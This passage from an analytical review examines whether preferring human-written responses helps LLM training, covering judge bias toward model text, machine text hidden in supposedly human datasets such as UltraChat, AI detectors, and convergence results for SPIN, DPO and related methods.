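However, the human figures come from only 13 research assistants, about six for each kind of item, and the models are now old. When GPT-3.5 wrote the machine versions of the film summaries, people and models chose them about equally often (57% and 56%).

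Tutone and colleagues found a similar gap with newer writers. Human readers rated the writers' and the models' stories about equally, with significant differences on only two of 11 qualities. Llama 3.3, acting as the judge, rated the models' stories significantly higher on all 11. It gave every model story full marks for six qualities, including creativity and originality. The study tested only one model as a judge, so others may be less biased.

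Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, controlled for length. They used human summaries of 95 to 105 words, asked models for summaries of about 100, and counted a verdict only if the judge made the same choice with the order reversed. All nine judges, which were models with between 1 and about 12 billion parameters, rarely chose the human summary. All but the smallest favoured model summaries most when those summaries shared few phrases with the human version.

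No people judged these summaries. Some of the human ones were the CNN and Daily Mail highlights that Stiennon and colleagues had found inadequate, so the judges may sometimes have been right. But they also favoured summaries by a model with only 1 billion parameters, which suggests they were responding partly to a familiar style.

### When answers can be checked

There is much weaker evidence that model judges favour their own text even when it is provably wrong. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) examined mathematics, factual questions and code, using tasks with known correct answers. Stronger models preferred their own answers more, but largely because those answers were better. Judges still chose their own wrong answers at times, mainly on questions they answered badly, but did so less often when they reasoned at length before deciding.

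A judge's uncertainty can look like self-preference. A judge that can't tell which answer is right will guess, and so choose its own wrong answer about half the time. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduced four well-known studies and found that uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference they measured. Half of the reported effects were no longer statistically significant after adjustment for uncertainty.

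In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) had four mid-tier models write drafts that broke an instruction, such as using only capital letters. They then offered corrections that a program had confirmed as improvements. The model that wrote the draft rejected the correction 15.3% of the time, and a different model rejected it 20.4% of the time. With 85 drafts, the difference could easily be due to chance, and the study could have missed a small bias. The models also had to accept or reject a correction rather than choose between two finished responses.

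So critics can reasonably use model judges when answers can be checked and the judge is good at the task. Model judges remain a poor way to compare human and model stories, which have no answer key. The judges in Laurito's and Fang's experiments also favoured text by *other* models, so evidence that judges don't favour their own text doesn't rule out a bias towards model text in general.

### What a sound comparison needs

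A blind comparison has to hide the source, which takes more than removing names. Readers in Hannover and in Cun and colleagues' study usually recognised the chatbot's text anyway. After readers have chosen a text, researchers should ask them to guess its source and check whether the result changes among those who guessed wrongly. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) reports that model judges' scores for a text can shift with the author named on it, so the source should be hidden from them too.

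Researchers should also control for length, preferably by giving both writers the same limit. If the texts already exist, they can reverse which one is longer, as Yang and colleagues did, or adjust for length afterwards, though either method can also remove useful detail. To test other features, researchers should rewrite one text so that only the feature in question changes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses such rewrites to test whether preference models favor jargon or vagueness, with instructions to keep the specific version about as long as the vague one.

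The judges must be able to check facts and have time to do it. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study spent a median of 1.9 minutes on each comparison, while the graders for *GDPval* averaged more than an hour. A detailed scoring guide doesn't necessarily solve the problem. When the lawyers scored answers against criteria written by legal experts, the better answer scored higher only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half, even though scoring took more than twice as long as comparing. In OpenAI's HealthBench, a model applies the scoring guide, which adds the risk that the judge favours model text.

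An outcome is better evidence than anyone's preference if it reflects the quality of the text, as when code passes its tests or a calculation is correct. Yang and colleagues point out that a client with a strong legal brief can lose because the facts are against them, so the result is weak evidence of which brief was better. Book sales have a similar weakness because they depend on publicity as well as prose.

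A fair contest between human and model writers requires that the humans have the same instructions and background material as the model, enough time, and a reason to use it. Otherwise, a human loss may only show that a busy person wrote a short reply. To measure the accuracy of an authorship label, a developer instead needs a random sample of the human responses already in the dataset, including the hurried ones, because those are the texts the label will mark as better.

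## Whether text labelled human was written by humans

An authorship label relies on a record of who wrote each response, and that record can be wrong. If a model wrote the response labelled human, the label marks one machine-written response as better than another. This happened in some of the best-known research on authorship labels.

### The dataset behind self-play fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues call the chosen responses in SPIN human-annotated, but they also explain that the responses came from UltraChat200k, a selection from about 1.4 million dialogues "produced using OpenAI's Turbo APIs". Ding, Chen and colleagues, who introduced the full dataset in *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations*, state that it "does not involve human queries". One model wrote the user's turns and another wrote the responses.

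Both responses in every SPIN pair therefore came from a machine, and the one labelled human came from the stronger model. SPIN's higher benchmark scores show that a small model can improve by imitating a better one, a process usually called *distillation*, but they provide little evidence about human writing. Chen and colleagues prove that SPIN's training settles only when the model's responses follow the same distribution as the dataset's. They conclude that human data limits how good the model can become, although in their experiments the limit was set by responses from an OpenAI chatbot.

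SPIN beat DPO, which learned from ordinary preference labels, but both methods depended on OpenAI's models. SPIN trained on answers from those models, and DPO trained on pairs that GPT-4 had judged. SPIN therefore had a stronger model's help too, though it appeared not to need it.

Defenders of the authorship label can still cite SPIN as evidence that labelling responses by source works when one source is much better than the other, but they need separate evidence that human writers are that much better. A direct test would repeat SPIN's procedure with responses that people are known to have written. DITTO comes closest to this, but some of its participants started from GPT-4's drafts.

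Two later variants don't fill the gap, because they used the same dataset. For SPACE, Wang and colleagues also drew 50,000 prompts and responses from UltraChat200k and called the responses human-annotated, though a chatbot had written them. When supervised fine-tuning on more of these chatbot responses brought little improvement, they concluded that additional human-annotated responses were of limited benefit.

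*Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces the other variant, T-SPIN. It adds a third response, which the model wrote before any self-play, and trains the model to favour its recent responses over these early ones. This still provides a training signal when the recent responses match the dataset's. T-SPIN did about as well as supervised fine-tuning while using a quarter of the data, but its 50,000 "annotated samples" also came from UltraChat200k. The three papers provide useful evidence about training methods but no independent evidence about human authors.

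### How often paid writers use a model

People paid to write new text may use a chatbot, so commissioning text doesn't guarantee that humans wrote it. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) was an early attempt to measure how often this happens on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website where people do small tasks for pay. In June 2023, 44 workers submitted 46 summaries of medical research abstracts, for a dollar per summary.

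The researchers trained a classifier to detect machine text, using 320 ChatGPT summaries of the same abstracts, the abstracts themselves, and 128 summaries that workers had written for a 2019 study. It flagged 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) as machine-written at a confidence threshold of 50%, and 15 (33%) at a threshold of 98%. With so few summaries, the lower figure could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 45%.

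Records of what the workers typed and pasted supported the estimate. Workers typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five as human. Of the 13 pasted summaries that shared little text with the original abstract, it flagged 10 as machine-written. But summarising is easy to hand to a chatbot, so the estimate may be too high for other kinds of writing.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, found that the platform makes a large difference. In July and August 2025, they ran a survey about drones on MTurk and on Prolific, a platform aimed at academic researchers. They suspected participants of using a model if they copied text from the survey and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted something into every open-ended question, or admitted using one.

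| Platform and version of the survey | Participants | Suspected of using a model |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific, 5 minutes | 50 | 8% |
| Prolific, 10 minutes | 50 | 2% |
| Prolific, with a request not to use AI | 50 | 0% |
| MTurk, 5 minutes | 49 | 83.7% |
| MTurk, copying and pasting disabled | 51 | at least 27.5% |

The 8% figure for Prolific represents only four people, so the true rate could be from about 3% to 19%, and the request not to use AI may have made no difference. The gap between the platforms is far too large to be chance. However, about 41% of the MTurk participants had closely related internet addresses, so a few coordinated operators may account for many of the suspect answers. Xu and Malkin also had no independent way to confirm who had written each answer.

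Asking participants whether they used a model isn't a dependable check. None of the Prolific participants admitted using one, including the five suspected of it. Yet in an earlier survey that Xu and Malkin cite, 34% of participants said they had. Their review also includes estimates that 21% of focus group participants used a model and that about 30% of open-ended survey answers involved one. In another study, up to 45% of participants copied or pasted text, though that doesn't prove they used a model.

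Researchers who collect text this way often notice the problem. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had paid online workers for written answers, 38 of them for studies that included training machine learning models. Forty-four had seen machine-written answers in their data. This figure counts researchers who noticed any such text, so it doesn't measure how much there was. Six of the 44 kept the suspect answers without marking them, which can leave machine text in a dataset described as human.

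### Firms that sell expert writing

Most of these workers earned a dollar or two for a few minutes' work. Companies that sell training data hire professionals and pay them much better, but they have had similar problems. Futurism describes internal documents about a Scale AI programme that was supposed to supply Google with experts' work between March 2023 and April 2024. According to the documents, contributors flooded it with "spam", which included gibberish, false information and text generated by GPT. Scale AI replied that it had safeguards to remove spam before customers received anything, according to ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025). The documents show that contributors submitted machine text, but not how much of it reached Google.

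In a more recent case, several contractors working on OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI, according to *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026). *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that the internal rules ban ChatGPT, the writing assistant Grammarly and AI detectors.

These contractors had used AI to complete *evaluation* tasks, which is also a problem for critics of the authorship label. Critics want a reader to compare the two responses, but a paid reader can ask a chatbot which is better. The developer then pays for a human judgment but gets a model's, along with any bias the model has towards machine text.

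凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) describes working conditions at Mercor, a data company whose customers have included OpenAI and Anthropic. On one project, several hundred people wrote questions for a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results. One writer, who had lost a marketing job to AI, had to install monitoring software before starting. The project stopped without warning two days after she began, and a supervisor later told everyone it was over.

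Insecure work like this gives people a reason to finish as many tasks as they can while the project lasts. Monitoring and review make using a chatbot riskier, but none of these reports measures how often expert writers use one anyway.

### What hidden machine text does to the label

Undisclosed machine text doesn't always make an authorship label less accurate. Suppose a model secretly wrote a share $c$ of the "human" responses. If $h$ is how often the genuine human responses are better than those of the model in training, and $m$ is how often the disguised machine responses are, then

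$$\text{label accuracy} = (1-c)\,h + c\,m.$$

If a third of the responses labelled human are disguised machine text and the genuine human responses win 70% of the time, the label's accuracy depends on which chatbot the workers used. With a chatbot no better than the model in training, $m$ is about 50% and the accuracy falls to 63%. With a much stronger one that wins 85% of the time, the accuracy rises to 75%. In SPIN's case, all the responses labelled human were machine text ($c = 1$), and the labels seem to have worked well.

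A blind comparison on a random sample still correctly estimates the label's accuracy for that dataset, whoever wrote the text. But the developer is wrong to credit the result to human skill and expect the same from new writers who do their own work. Even when the labels are accurate about quality, the developer has overpaid because, as Veselovsky and colleagues point out, it is cheaper to get a model's text directly from the model.

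### AI detectors

Software that detects machine text is the easiest check, since it needs only the text. In 2023, GPTZero caught six of ten summaries that Veselovsky and colleagues had generated with ChatGPT. Their own classifier was 99% accurate, but they had trained it on examples from the same task and chatbot. A developer collecting answers to thousands of different prompts can't easily build a similar classifier.

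Detectors have improved since then on text from simple prompts, but they can still fail almost completely on other text, as Pangram did with the fine-tuned models' imitations of famous authors. Velutharambath and colleagues report that detectors also get much worse on paraphrased text and on text unlike their training data. They conclude that reliable detection isn't yet feasible for the short written answers that researchers buy online. A worker can make detection even harder by telling the chatbot to avoid familiar signs, such as frequent dashes.

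The same detector can be adequate for labelling authorship on one platform and useless on another, because the label's reliability depends on how much machine text remains among the responses that pass. Suppose a detector catches 60% of machine text and never flags human text. If 8 of 100 responses are machine-written, about 3 of the 95 that pass will be machine text. If 84 are machine-written, as on MTurk, the detector removes 50, and 34 of the 50 that pass are still machine text.

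Real detectors also flag some human writing as machine-written. These errors may become more frequent because, according to research that Xu and Malkin cite, people have begun to use more of the words common in model output. Discarding every flagged response would remove some human writing and leave a sample that looks less like machine prose than human writing as a whole does.

### Keystroke records

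A developer can record how a text is written instead of examining the finished version. These records sometimes contain direct evidence of chatbot use. One of Xu and Malkin's participants pasted an answer containing "Ask ChatGPT", the label of a button in the chatbot's interface, and deleted those words before submitting. Suspect answers were harder to spot without such records. Two researchers who read the responses thought 11 of the 46 suspected participants had written their own.

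Blocking copy and paste worked less well than recording it. When it was blocked, 29.4% of MTurk participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open-ended question. Keystroke data was also missing entirely from 13.7% of the responses, perhaps because participants had disabled the code that collected it.

Xu and Malkin's method can't detect someone who reads a chatbot's answer on another screen and retypes it. They think this is rare because retyping a short survey answer saves no time, but retyping does save time on expert writing. At 40 words a minute, a 450-word story excerpt takes about 11 minutes to retype, far less than most people would need to write one. Retyping should involve fewer pauses and revisions than composing, but a determined writer, or software that imitates human typing, could add them.

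### Supervised writing and older text

Authorship can be established more firmly when someone watches the text being written. In a pilot study, Xu and Malkin supervised 88 student volunteers, randomly assigned to use a model or not. The researchers knew which students had used one, but the students didn't behave like online workers, who often visited other websites during the survey. Supervision may also change the writing. The best human answers in the medical studies came from physicians with hours to spend and reference works to consult, conditions that are hard to provide in a supervised room. Remote monitoring, as at Mercor, allows more normal working conditions but can miss a second device.

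Researchers can label text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as human without having supervised the writers, provided the date is reliable. Veselovsky and colleagues relied on this when they used summaries from 2019 as their examples of human writing. Some machine text existed before ChatGPT, but few people had access to a model that could write a convincing answer.

Judged by date, the Reddit summaries and news highlights in Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 study are among the most securely human texts in the debate, but they are also among those that did worst. A text's date is evidence of who wrote it, not of how good it is. Old text also doesn't cover recent events, and it is often already in a model's pretraining data. Newer web text isn't a safe substitute for paid writing, since people use models to write it too.

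### When a person and a model both wrote the text

Even a complete record of how someone wrote a text may not settle whether to call it human. When creative writers corrected machine-written paragraphs, most of the final words may still have been the model's, even though a skilled person had judged all of them. If a doctor instead works out the right advice and asks a model to improve the wording, the words are largely the model's but the judgement is the doctor's.

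Some text labelled human was also written by someone other than the person who submitted it. In Veselovsky and colleagues' study, workers had pasted text into 41 of the 46 summaries, and many had reused long passages from the abstracts.

Researchers usually can't distinguish these cases. Xu and Malkin count any help with an open-ended answer as use of a model, because they can't tell a polished answer from a fully generated one. Velutharambath and colleagues report that detectors trained on purely human and purely machine text also do poorly on mixtures. They add that even light editing by a model can change a text's meaning and voice, so a rule that permits "polishing" may permit more than intended. By contrast, OpenAI's contractors break the rules if they correct a sentence with Grammarly.

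When a person and an AI both helped write a text, whether to label it human or AI depends on why authorship was supposed to matter. Someone who trusts human text for an expert's skill could accept a doctor's AI-polished advice as human, provided the doctor checked the final wording. Someone who values a text for having come from a person might not, and in Raj and colleagues' experiments readers gave a human who had worked with AI about as little credit as AI alone. A developer can at least record who drafted the response, who revised it and what tools they used, which a single label would omit.

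## What a model learns from authorship labels

Even if every authorship label is correct, training on the labels may not improve a model. It makes the model respond more like the human writers, which helps only if their responses were better than the model's. If the model's responses were better, then where responses differ in quality, most of the labels favour the worse ones. The model may also learn to sound human without learning what makes a response good.

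### Where self-play fine-tuning settles

Chen and colleagues proved two theorems about the outcome of repeated rounds of SPIN. Let $p_t(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ at the start of round $t$, and $p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)$ the probability that the dataset's writers give it.

Their Theorem 5.2 applies to a family of convex, decreasing losses that includes SPIN's. It assumes that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the writers' responses exactly, and it has two halves:

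- If $p_t = p_{\text{data}}$, the current model already minimises the loss for every $\lambda$.
- If $p_t \neq p_{\text{data}}$, there is some $\lambda$ for which the current model does not minimise the loss, so training with that $\lambda$ can still change it.

Theorem 5.4 gives the size of the change for the logistic loss that SPIN uses. If training reaches the minimum and the model can represent the result, then

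$$p_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{p_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}.$$

Rescaling the right-hand side to sum to one gives the new probabilities. The formula doesn't include the quality of a response. A response tends to become more likely if the writers give it more often than the model does, and less likely if they give it less often.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, one good and one bad. The human writers give the good answer 60% of the time, and the model gives it 80% of the time. With $\lambda = 1$, the $p_t$ terms cancel and the new model copies the writers exactly, so its share of good answers drops to 60%.

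With $\lambda = 2$, the new odds of a good answer are the geometric mean of the model's odds and the writers' odds. The model's odds are 4 and the writers' are 1.5, so the new odds are $\sqrt{4 \times 1.5} \approx 2.45$, which is a 71% chance of a good answer. A second round lowers that to 66%. The table shows three rounds for this model and for a weaker one that starts at 40%.

| Start | $\lambda$ | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
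|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 80% | 2 | 71% | 66% | 63% |
| 40% | 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 40% | 2 | 50% | 55% | 58% |
| 80% | 0.5 | 36% | 80% | 36% |
| 40% | 0.5 | 77% | 40% | 77% |

The same rule makes the stronger model worse and the weaker model better. Defenders of the authorship label can therefore accept the theorems and still defend the label when the model starts out worse than the human writers.

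The last two rows show that the writers' level isn't a strict limit on every round. When $\lambda$ is below 1, a round overshoots, so the weaker model briefly does better than the writers and the stronger one falls well below them. Chen and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda$ as the model approaches the data, which makes the steps smaller.

In practice, training stops after a fixed number of passes and may never reach the minimum. But overshooting might explain why scores sometimes rise and fall between rounds. When Wang and colleagues ran SPIN for their paper on SPACE, its score on school mathematics problems went from 38.3 after the first round to 32.9, 40.3, 34.9 and 34.7 in later rounds. Other kinds of instability could produce the same pattern.

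Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of human responses "inherently imposes a ceiling on the performance" of the model, and they suggest that a target that changes over time might raise that ceiling.

In the Southampton example, one round of training moved the model closer to the dataset's answer. The model stopped giving percentages for each kind of transport. Much like the dataset's answer, it now said that it lacked the latest statistics and named public transport as the most popular choice. If most commuters in fact drive, the model went from an answer that was right on the main point, though its figures were doubtful, to a more cautious one that was wrong.

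### The same limit in other methods

Pan and colleagues derived a similar result for DPO in general. Let $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$ be the distributions that the chosen and rejected responses come from, and assume that the two responses in a pair are independent draws. The model that minimises the DPO loss is then

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

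This holds even if the labels don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. If $\beta = 1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the other terms cancel and the trained model matches $\pi_c$, the source of the chosen responses. Pan and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect DPO to produce responses much better than the chosen ones. As with SPIN, a smaller $\beta$ allows some overshooting.

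They also studied a simplified version of DPO, close to what SPIN does, in which the chosen responses stay fixed while the model keeps generating new rejected ones. They found that this version essentially reduces to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses.

*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) shows that SPIN is a form of *adversarial imitation learning*, an older method from robotics. In this method, a scorer learns to tell an expert's behaviour from a learner's, while the learner adjusts its behaviour to score well. SPIN uses one language model in both roles, and its training minimises a statistical distance between the model's responses and the expert's. That distance is zero only when the two match, so the training corrects a model that has become better than the expert just as it corrects one that is worse.

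Li and colleagues point out that for some prompts the dataset's response may be no better than the model's, or even partly worse, which makes the label ambiguous or wrong. They propose changing the loss to make such pairs less disruptive.

### Whether an imitator can beat its teachers

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) provides a good objection to the idea of a ceiling. A model trained to play chess by imitating game transcripts sometimes played better than every player in its training data.

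They proved that low-temperature sampling can make this possible. A model normally picks each response with the probability it assigns to it. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales, so a low temperature favours the responses that were already most likely. If different players make different mistakes, the good move may be the most common one even though each player often misses it. Choosing the most common move then removes many individual errors.

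The same thing can happen in the two-answer example. A model that copies the human writers exactly gives the good answer 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares the odds to 2.25, so the model gives the good answer 69% of the time. As the temperature approaches zero, that rate approaches 100%. The theorems limit the distribution the model learns, so they don't rule out getting better answers by sampling from it differently.

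But lowering the temperature helps only with mistakes that the writers don't share. If they gave the good answer 40% of the time and all made the same mistake otherwise, a temperature of 0.5 would reduce the share of good answers to 31%. Many of the forum physicians' replies were too short, for instance, and picking the most typical reply wouldn't fix that.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways a model can surpass its sources. The first, skill denoising, is averaging out errors. Roughly, skill selection means drawing on whichever expert is strong on a topic, and skill generalization means combining what several experts know to handle something none of them covered. They tested these ideas with simulated experts who had different areas of knowledge, and found that several kinds of diversity in the data help.

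This is a good reason to collect responses from many human writers, but a weak reason to use authorship labels, because supervised fine-tuning imitates the same writers without marking the model's own responses as worse. A lower temperature would also help a model without the extra training. At a temperature of 0.5, the model that began at 80% would reach 94%, compared with 69% after SPIN had brought it down to the writers' level. For fiction, a low temperature may make the writing worse, because the most likely wording is often a cliché.

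### What wrong labels do

The fall from 80% to 60% can also be explained by counting labels. If the human writer and the model answer independently, there are three kinds of pair:

| Human's answer | Model's answer | Share of pairs | Authorship label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Bad | 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% | Right |
| Bad | Good | 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% | Wrong |
| Same as the model's | Same as the human's | 48% + 8% = 56% | Empty |

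An empty pair contains the same answer twice, so it can't teach the model to prefer either. Among the pairs that differ, the label is wrong nearly three times as often as it is right. The effect of a round of training follows from these shares:

$$\text{new odds of a good answer} = \text{old odds} \times \left(\frac{\text{share of right labels}}{\text{share of wrong labels}}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

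With $\lambda = 1$, the new odds are $4 \times 12/32 = 1.5$, which is 60% again. At this ceiling, the model gives good answers as often as the writers do, so 24% of the labels are right, 24% are wrong, and training has no further effect on average.

Comparing the responses removes this ceiling, because a reader's accuracy needn't fall to 50% when the model catches up with the writers. Suppose a reader picks the better answer in 84% of the pairs that differ, as the rough estimate for Stiennon and colleagues' labellers implied. There are then 5.25 right labels for every wrong one, and one round with $\lambda = 1$ raises the model from 80% to about 95%. The model reaches a new limit only where readers can no longer tell which answer is better, or where they share a bias.

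Even a perfect reader comparing two responses can reward only qualities that at least one of them has. Pan and colleagues prove this limit for DPO in a simplified setting. Human responses are therefore still worth including in the comparison.

### Always choosing the human translation

In *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the human response is always labeled as preferred. They reused Xu and colleagues' human, GPT-4 and ALMA translations and again trained ALMA with contrastive preference optimization (CPO). For comparison, they tried supervised fine-tuning on the chosen translations alone.

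In one version of the experiment, the researchers always labeled the human translation as chosen and a machine translation with a lower score from the scoring model XCOMET as rejected. They discarded the sentence if the human translation scored higher than neither of the two machine translations.

Another version amounts to a pure authorship label. The researchers ranked the translations with chrF, which counts the character sequences each one shares with the human translation. The human translation matches itself perfectly, so it won every time, and the machine translation least like it lost. The table gives XCOMET scores on a separate test set.

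| Chosen translation | Training | Into English | From English |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA before this training | None | 87.80 | 91.91 |
| Highest XCOMET score of the three | CPO | 89.95 | 92.75 |
| Human, if it outscored a machine translation | CPO | 81.95 | 86.97 |
| Human, if it outscored a machine translation | Supervised fine-tuning | 88.04 | 92.35 |
| Human, always | CPO | 78.51 | 88.89 |
| Human, always | Supervised fine-tuning | 87.61 | 92.20 |

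CPO made ALMA worse than before training whenever the human translation was automatically labeled as preferred, but improved it in both translation directions when another translation could be preferred instead.

Wrong labels probably account for some of the damage. Always choosing the human translation did the most harm for translation into English, where ALMA's translation scored higher than the human one on XCOMET for 60% of Xu and colleagues' sentences. But wrong labels can't be the whole explanation, because scores still fell by five or six points in the version that discarded sentences, even though every remaining label matched XCOMET's scores.

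Supervised fine-tuning on the human translations left the scores almost unchanged or slightly higher, so the translations were not harmful in themselves. The harm came from combining them with rejected machine translations under CPO's loss. In a separate experiment, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that CPO worked poorly when the quality gap between the chosen and rejected translations was too wide, or when the rejected ones were extremely good or extremely bad.

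XCOMET scores are automatic and may favour machine text, but that can't explain the result, because training the model to prefer human translations also made its own translations less like them. With the pure authorship label, the average chrF score fell from 58.5 to 45.3 for translation into English and from 49.5 to 42.5 for translation from English. So the theorems about SPIN, which assume that each round finds the best possible solution, may predict better results than training with other losses achieves in practice.

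Labelling by source can fail even when the source is a strong model. Always choosing GPT-4's translation raised ALMA's XCOMET score to 89.69 when translating into English but lowered it to 90.50 when translating from English.

### Learning to recognise the author

In the two-answer example, more than half the pairs provided no training signal because both answers were the same. Real responses almost never match word for word, so even when two are equally good, the label marks one as better and the model can learn from whatever distinguishes them. In authorship-labelled pairs, the most consistent difference may be the author's style.

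Suppose the answers in the example also contain traces of who wrote them, such as a typing error or a stock phrase. A scorer that always chose the better answer, and chose at random when the two were equally good, would agree with the authorship label in only 40% of pairs. Training would favour a scorer that ignored quality and chose the answer with the human style, because it could agree with the label in nearly all pairs.

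Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, describe this problem in robots that learn by adversarial imitation. At first the robot usually fails, so the scorer can separate its attempts from the expert's by whether the task got done. As the robot improves, that difference disappears. The scorer is still trained to tell the two apart, so it learns to use irrelevant features of the images, such as the lighting. The robot then gets low scores even when it succeeds.

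Authorship labels create the same conditions for language models. Early in training, the human-written response may also be the better one. Once the model's responses are as good as the human ones, the labels carry information only about authorship. This may be why Xia and colleagues' reward model did poorly when they trained it directly on human and machine stories, and why Yuan and colleagues' human-likeness scores were such weak predictors of which answers people preferred.

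Reward models can pick up shortcuts from ordinary preference labels too. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a reward model that ranked a wrong answer to a mathematics problem above 99.8% of the responses it had scored. The answer was long and set out its reasoning in steps, but it also ignored the required format. This single case was chosen to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how common such mistakes are.

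*RM-Bench* (2024) is a more systematic test. For each prompt, it has a correct response and an incorrect one, each in three versions: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with headings and other formatting. The test can therefore pair a plain correct answer with an elaborate wrong one. Researchers still use it, and *RightDiff* (November 2026) includes it because it measures whether a reward model puts substance ahead of style.

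A developer can also check the training pairs for shortcuts. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) describes such a check on its own data, in which the researchers trained basic classifiers to guess the chosen response from stylistic features alone. None was right more than 65% of the time. The researchers also paraphrased the responses, and reward models still preferred the same ones.

Authorship-labelled pairs would probably do much worse on the first check, because detectors easily recognise text from prompted models. A result near 100% would show that a model could have learned only style, though not that it had. Paraphrasing both responses with the same model is a reasonable precaution, but it may also remove the distinctive wording that made a good writer's response valuable.

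How much harm a shortcut does depends on the training method. In SPIN and DPO, the language model is also the scorer, so as it learns to favour human style, it learns to write that way. That is useful if the style is a good novelist's but harmful if it is a hurried forum user's. A separate reward model is riskier because, if it has learned to reward a human-sounding style, further training can teach the language model to produce that style whether or not the content is correct.

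### Changes that make training steadier

Several researchers have modified SPIN to stop its performance from deteriorating over repeated rounds. Their methods work better than the original, but they still use the dataset's responses as the target.

Li and colleagues limit how far apart the scores of the two responses can move. SPIN's loss always falls a little further when the gap between them grows. Their alternative gives each side a target score, $R$ for the dataset's response and $-R$ for the model's, and penalises the squared distance from it:

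$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{(x,\,y_d,\,y_m)} \Big[\big(\beta\, g_t(x, y_d) - R\big)^2 + \big(\beta\, g_t(x, y_m) + R\big)^2\Big]$$

As before, $g_t$ is the change in a response's log probability since the start of the round. A further term, omitted here, slows the change from one round to the next. Training became much steadier than under SPIN. The gradient norm, which measures how sharply the loss changes with the model's parameters, stayed roughly between 10 and 100, whereas under SPIN it began near 10,000 and fell to about 0.0001.

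The direction of training doesn't change, however. If we ignore the requirement that probabilities sum to one, the best score for a response under this loss is

$$R \times \frac{p_{\text{data}} - p_t}{p_{\text{data}} + p_t}.$$

For the model that gives the good answer 80% of the time, this comes to $-0.14R$ for the good answer and $+0.33R$ for the bad one. Bounded scores limit the damage a wrong label can do in one round, but the model still becomes less likely to give the good answer.

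Li and colleagues' method raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on four benchmarks from 63.2 to 66.7 in three rounds, while SPIN reached 64.8. A 14-billion-parameter model from the same family gained only about one point, from 72.9 to 74.0. This smaller gain would be expected if the stronger model had less to learn from the same responses, but it also had less room to improve on the benchmarks.

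SPACE, which scores the two responses separately, has a similar limitation. Wang and colleagues proved that minimising its loss makes the model match the dataset's distribution, and that a model which has reached that distribution stays there. They also showed that the loss raises a response's probability when $p_{\text{data}} > p_t$ and lowers it when $p_{\text{data}} < p_t$. In the two-answer example, the model gives the good answer 80% of the time and the writers give it 60% of the time, so SPACE would lower the model's rate to 60% in one round and keep it there.

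The SPACE paper presents stability as an advantage over SPIN, whose loss gives no direction when the two responses in a pair are identical. But across many pairs, if the model gives each answer as often as the human writers do, right and wrong labels balance and SPIN's loss, like SPACE's, is lowest where the model already is. The practical difference is probably that SPACE is less affected by the noise of real training.

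Generating more of the model's own responses didn't raise the limit either. When Wang and colleagues generated three for every response in the dataset instead of one, the average score after the first round was 51.25 rather than 50.18, but both versions scored 51.83 after the third. The extra responses improved the score in fewer rounds, though each round took nearly three times as many hours of computing.

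T-SPIN adds a comparison between the model's latest response and one from before self-play, which also steadies training. Wang and colleagues assume that the dataset's response is at least as good as the latest one, which is at least as good as the early one. Over five rounds, the average score on ten tasks rose from 38.56 to 43.47 with the extra comparison and reached 41.79 without it.

T-SPIN also fixes a mismatch between how SPIN scores responses and how the model generates them. SPIN scores a response by how much its probability has changed, so the dataset's response can score higher even though the model is still more likely to write its own. This was true of nearly half the pairs in SPIN's second round. T-SPIN scores a response by its current probability instead.

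T-SPIN's extra comparison labels the model's latest answer as better than its early one, which is reliable only if training has improved the model. Suppose a first round of training lowers the model from 80% good answers to 71%. The label would then be right in 14% of pairs and wrong in 23%. So when the model starts out better than the writers, T-SPIN adds a second set of labels that, like the first, are wrong more often than right. Wang and colleagues note that their annotated responses stay fixed throughout training, and they leave changing targets to future work.

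### Changes that can lift the ceiling

Lifting the ceiling requires dropping the assumption that the human response is always the target. Xu and Denil partly drop this assumption by still treating the expert's attempts as successes but treating the robot's as *unlabelled*, meaning an unsorted mixture of successes and failures.

A scorer can learn from such a mixture if the developer can estimate $\eta$, the share of the robot's attempts that succeed. The failures are what remains after subtracting the expected successes:

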